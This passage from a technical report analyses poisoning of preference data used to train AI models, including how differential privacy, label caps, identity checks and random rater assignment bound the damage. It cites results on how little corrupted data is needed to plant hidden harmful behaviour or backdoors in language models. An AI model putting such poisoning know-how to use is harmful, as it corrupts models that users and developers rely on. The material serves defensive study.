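They then tested attacks on two standard kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds noise to the finished model. They used a computer search to choose which records to alter and how.

| Data | Records | ε | Attacker's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 317 | 0.1 | Three different goals | Little effect with 10 altered records, and a growing effect from 20 to 100 |
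| Patients with back problems | 310 | 0.1 | Make the model classify a small cluster of abnormal cases as normal | Succeeded against both kinds of learner |
| Red wines | 1,598 | 1 | Make the model rate one poor wine highly | Effective with 100 altered records, or 6.3% |

With 100 records and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the attacker to reduce the cost by a factor of about 22,000, which leaves almost no theoretical protection. The attacks tested achieved less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic because it ignores how the particular learner works, or that stronger attacks may exist. They also found that attacks became more effective as ε increased from 0.1 to 0.5.

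Private training may also reduce poisoning in ways that the bound doesn't measure. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Hong and colleagues found that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are unusually large and point in unusual directions. DP-SGD counteracts both effects. This protection is probably weaker against raters who exaggerate mildly, because their labels resemble honest ones.

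Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to whole users. In federated learning, users' devices train copies of a model and send the changes to a central server. The server limits the total size of each user's change and adds noise, so a user with many records gets no extra influence. If the trained model gives its top answer an average confidence of F₁ and the runner-up F₂, and δ is zero, then k dishonest users can't change which answer comes out on top as long as

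k < ln(F₁/F₂) / (2ε).

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the model can tolerate ten dishonest users. Reducing ε to 0.01 would raise the number to 103 if the confidences stayed the same. But if the extra noise changed them to 0.40 and 0.35, the model could tolerate only six. Xie and colleagues' experiments on images and tweets confirmed that adding privacy strengthens this guarantee up to a point, then weakens it. The guarantee covered fewer dishonest users when honest users' data differed more, which is a concern for developers whose raters have varied tastes.

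Their formula for groups also implies that a nonzero δ matters little here. At ε = 0.01, a δ of one in a million adds at most 0.0002 to a group's possible gain, however large the group is.

Group guarantees for complicated training methods are easy to overstate. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) found that a 2023 analysis of DP-SGD had overlooked that several altered records can change a training step more than a single altered record can. It gives a corrected calculation and stronger guarantees, tested on two standard image datasets, but acknowledges that robustness can make a model less useful.

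According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, May 2026), the most popular provable defence is to train many models on different parts or samples of the data and let them vote. Rose and Oprea analyse one such method as if the developer drew one of the models at random. Suppose a developer divides the raters into 200 groups, trains a model on each group's labels and releases one of the models at random. Then m dishonest raters can affect at most m models, so they gain at most m/200, which is 0.5% for one rater and 25% for 50. These figures are close to those for ε = 0.01, but each model learns from only 1/200 of the data.

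### How much corrupted preference data matters

In ordinary preference training, a few carefully chosen labels can have a large effect. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a harmful hidden behaviour in a model trained with DPO, and reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. In the earlier example with 100,000 labels from 200 raters, each rater supplied 0.5% of the labels, so a single rater could carry out an attack of that size if they could choose which comparisons to label.

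Random mistakes do much less damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion. A rater who clicks at random gets about half of the labels wrong, so about a third of raters would have to click at random to halve the gap for the smaller model, and about two thirds for the larger.

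Random errors partly cancel, but an attacker can choose labels that all support the same aim. Uncoordinated exaggeration probably falls between these cases, because the raters' errors are biased in the same direction but the raters don't choose the most influential comparisons.

How much data an attacker must corrupt depends on their goal and on whether they can choose which labels to corrupt, so no single percentage marks the point at which corruption becomes dangerous. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes tests called PoisonBench, in which the effect grew log-linearly with the poisoned share, so small amounts had disproportionately large effects. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons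 may need a large number of them. The same paper also describes a 2026 attack that needs to reverse only a small, well-chosen subset of existing labels.

Adding privacy doesn't have to magnify this damage. Zhou and colleagues show that if the developer collects the labels first and then trains privately, the error from corrupted labels and the error from privacy noise add up. More data reduces the error from noise, but it doesn't remove a bias shared across labels. If 5% of the labels on a question are false in the same direction, the recorded preference can be wrong by up to five percentage points, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

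### Caps, identity checks and random assignment

Capping the number of labels per person makes the guarantee cover everything one rater controls again. In the earlier table for KL-regularised policies, reducing the number of labels per rater from 500 to 10 lowered the possible gain from nearly 100% to 8%. A limit on the total size of each person's contribution, like the one Xie and colleagues use, serves the same purpose without requiring the developer to discard labels.

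Identity checks restore the premise that each account belongs to a different person, and even imperfect checks are useful. If someone can pass the check five times, their possible gain at ε = 0.01 is 2.5%, compared with 46% for someone with 100 accounts. A developer needs both identity checks and a cap on labels per account, because a cap alone encourages people to open more accounts, and a check alone lets one person submit thousands of labels. Checks also require raters to reveal who they are, which may discourage people who value their privacy.

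Assigning comparisons to raters at random restores the premise that the labels on each subject come from the whole pool. Suppose 50 of 10,000 raters want to change a model's answer to one medical question, for which the developer will collect 100 labels from different raters. If raters can choose what to label, the group can supply half of the labels. If the developer assigns raters at random, the group will supply half a label on average, and five or more for only about one in 7,500 such questions. Random assignment works less well against a group with a broad aim, such as making all answers longer, because the group can pursue it on whatever comparisons it gets. The developer also cannot assign comparisons at random when chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts.

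None of these measures stops separate, real people from exaggerating in the same direction. A developer can change the rule so that exaggerating doesn't benefit raters, for example by using a median, or ask for less exaggerated answers and rely on raters' honesty.

Removing groups of raters whose answers look suspiciously alike is riskier, since people with an unusual background or need may honestly agree with each other. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that defences against poisoning often remove data from minority groups along with the poisoned data. In one case, this lowered their measure of performance on minority groups from 55% to 41%. Methods that gave minority data more weight also amplified the poison, in one case raising an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also combined the two approaches, but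 this didn't resolve the conflict.
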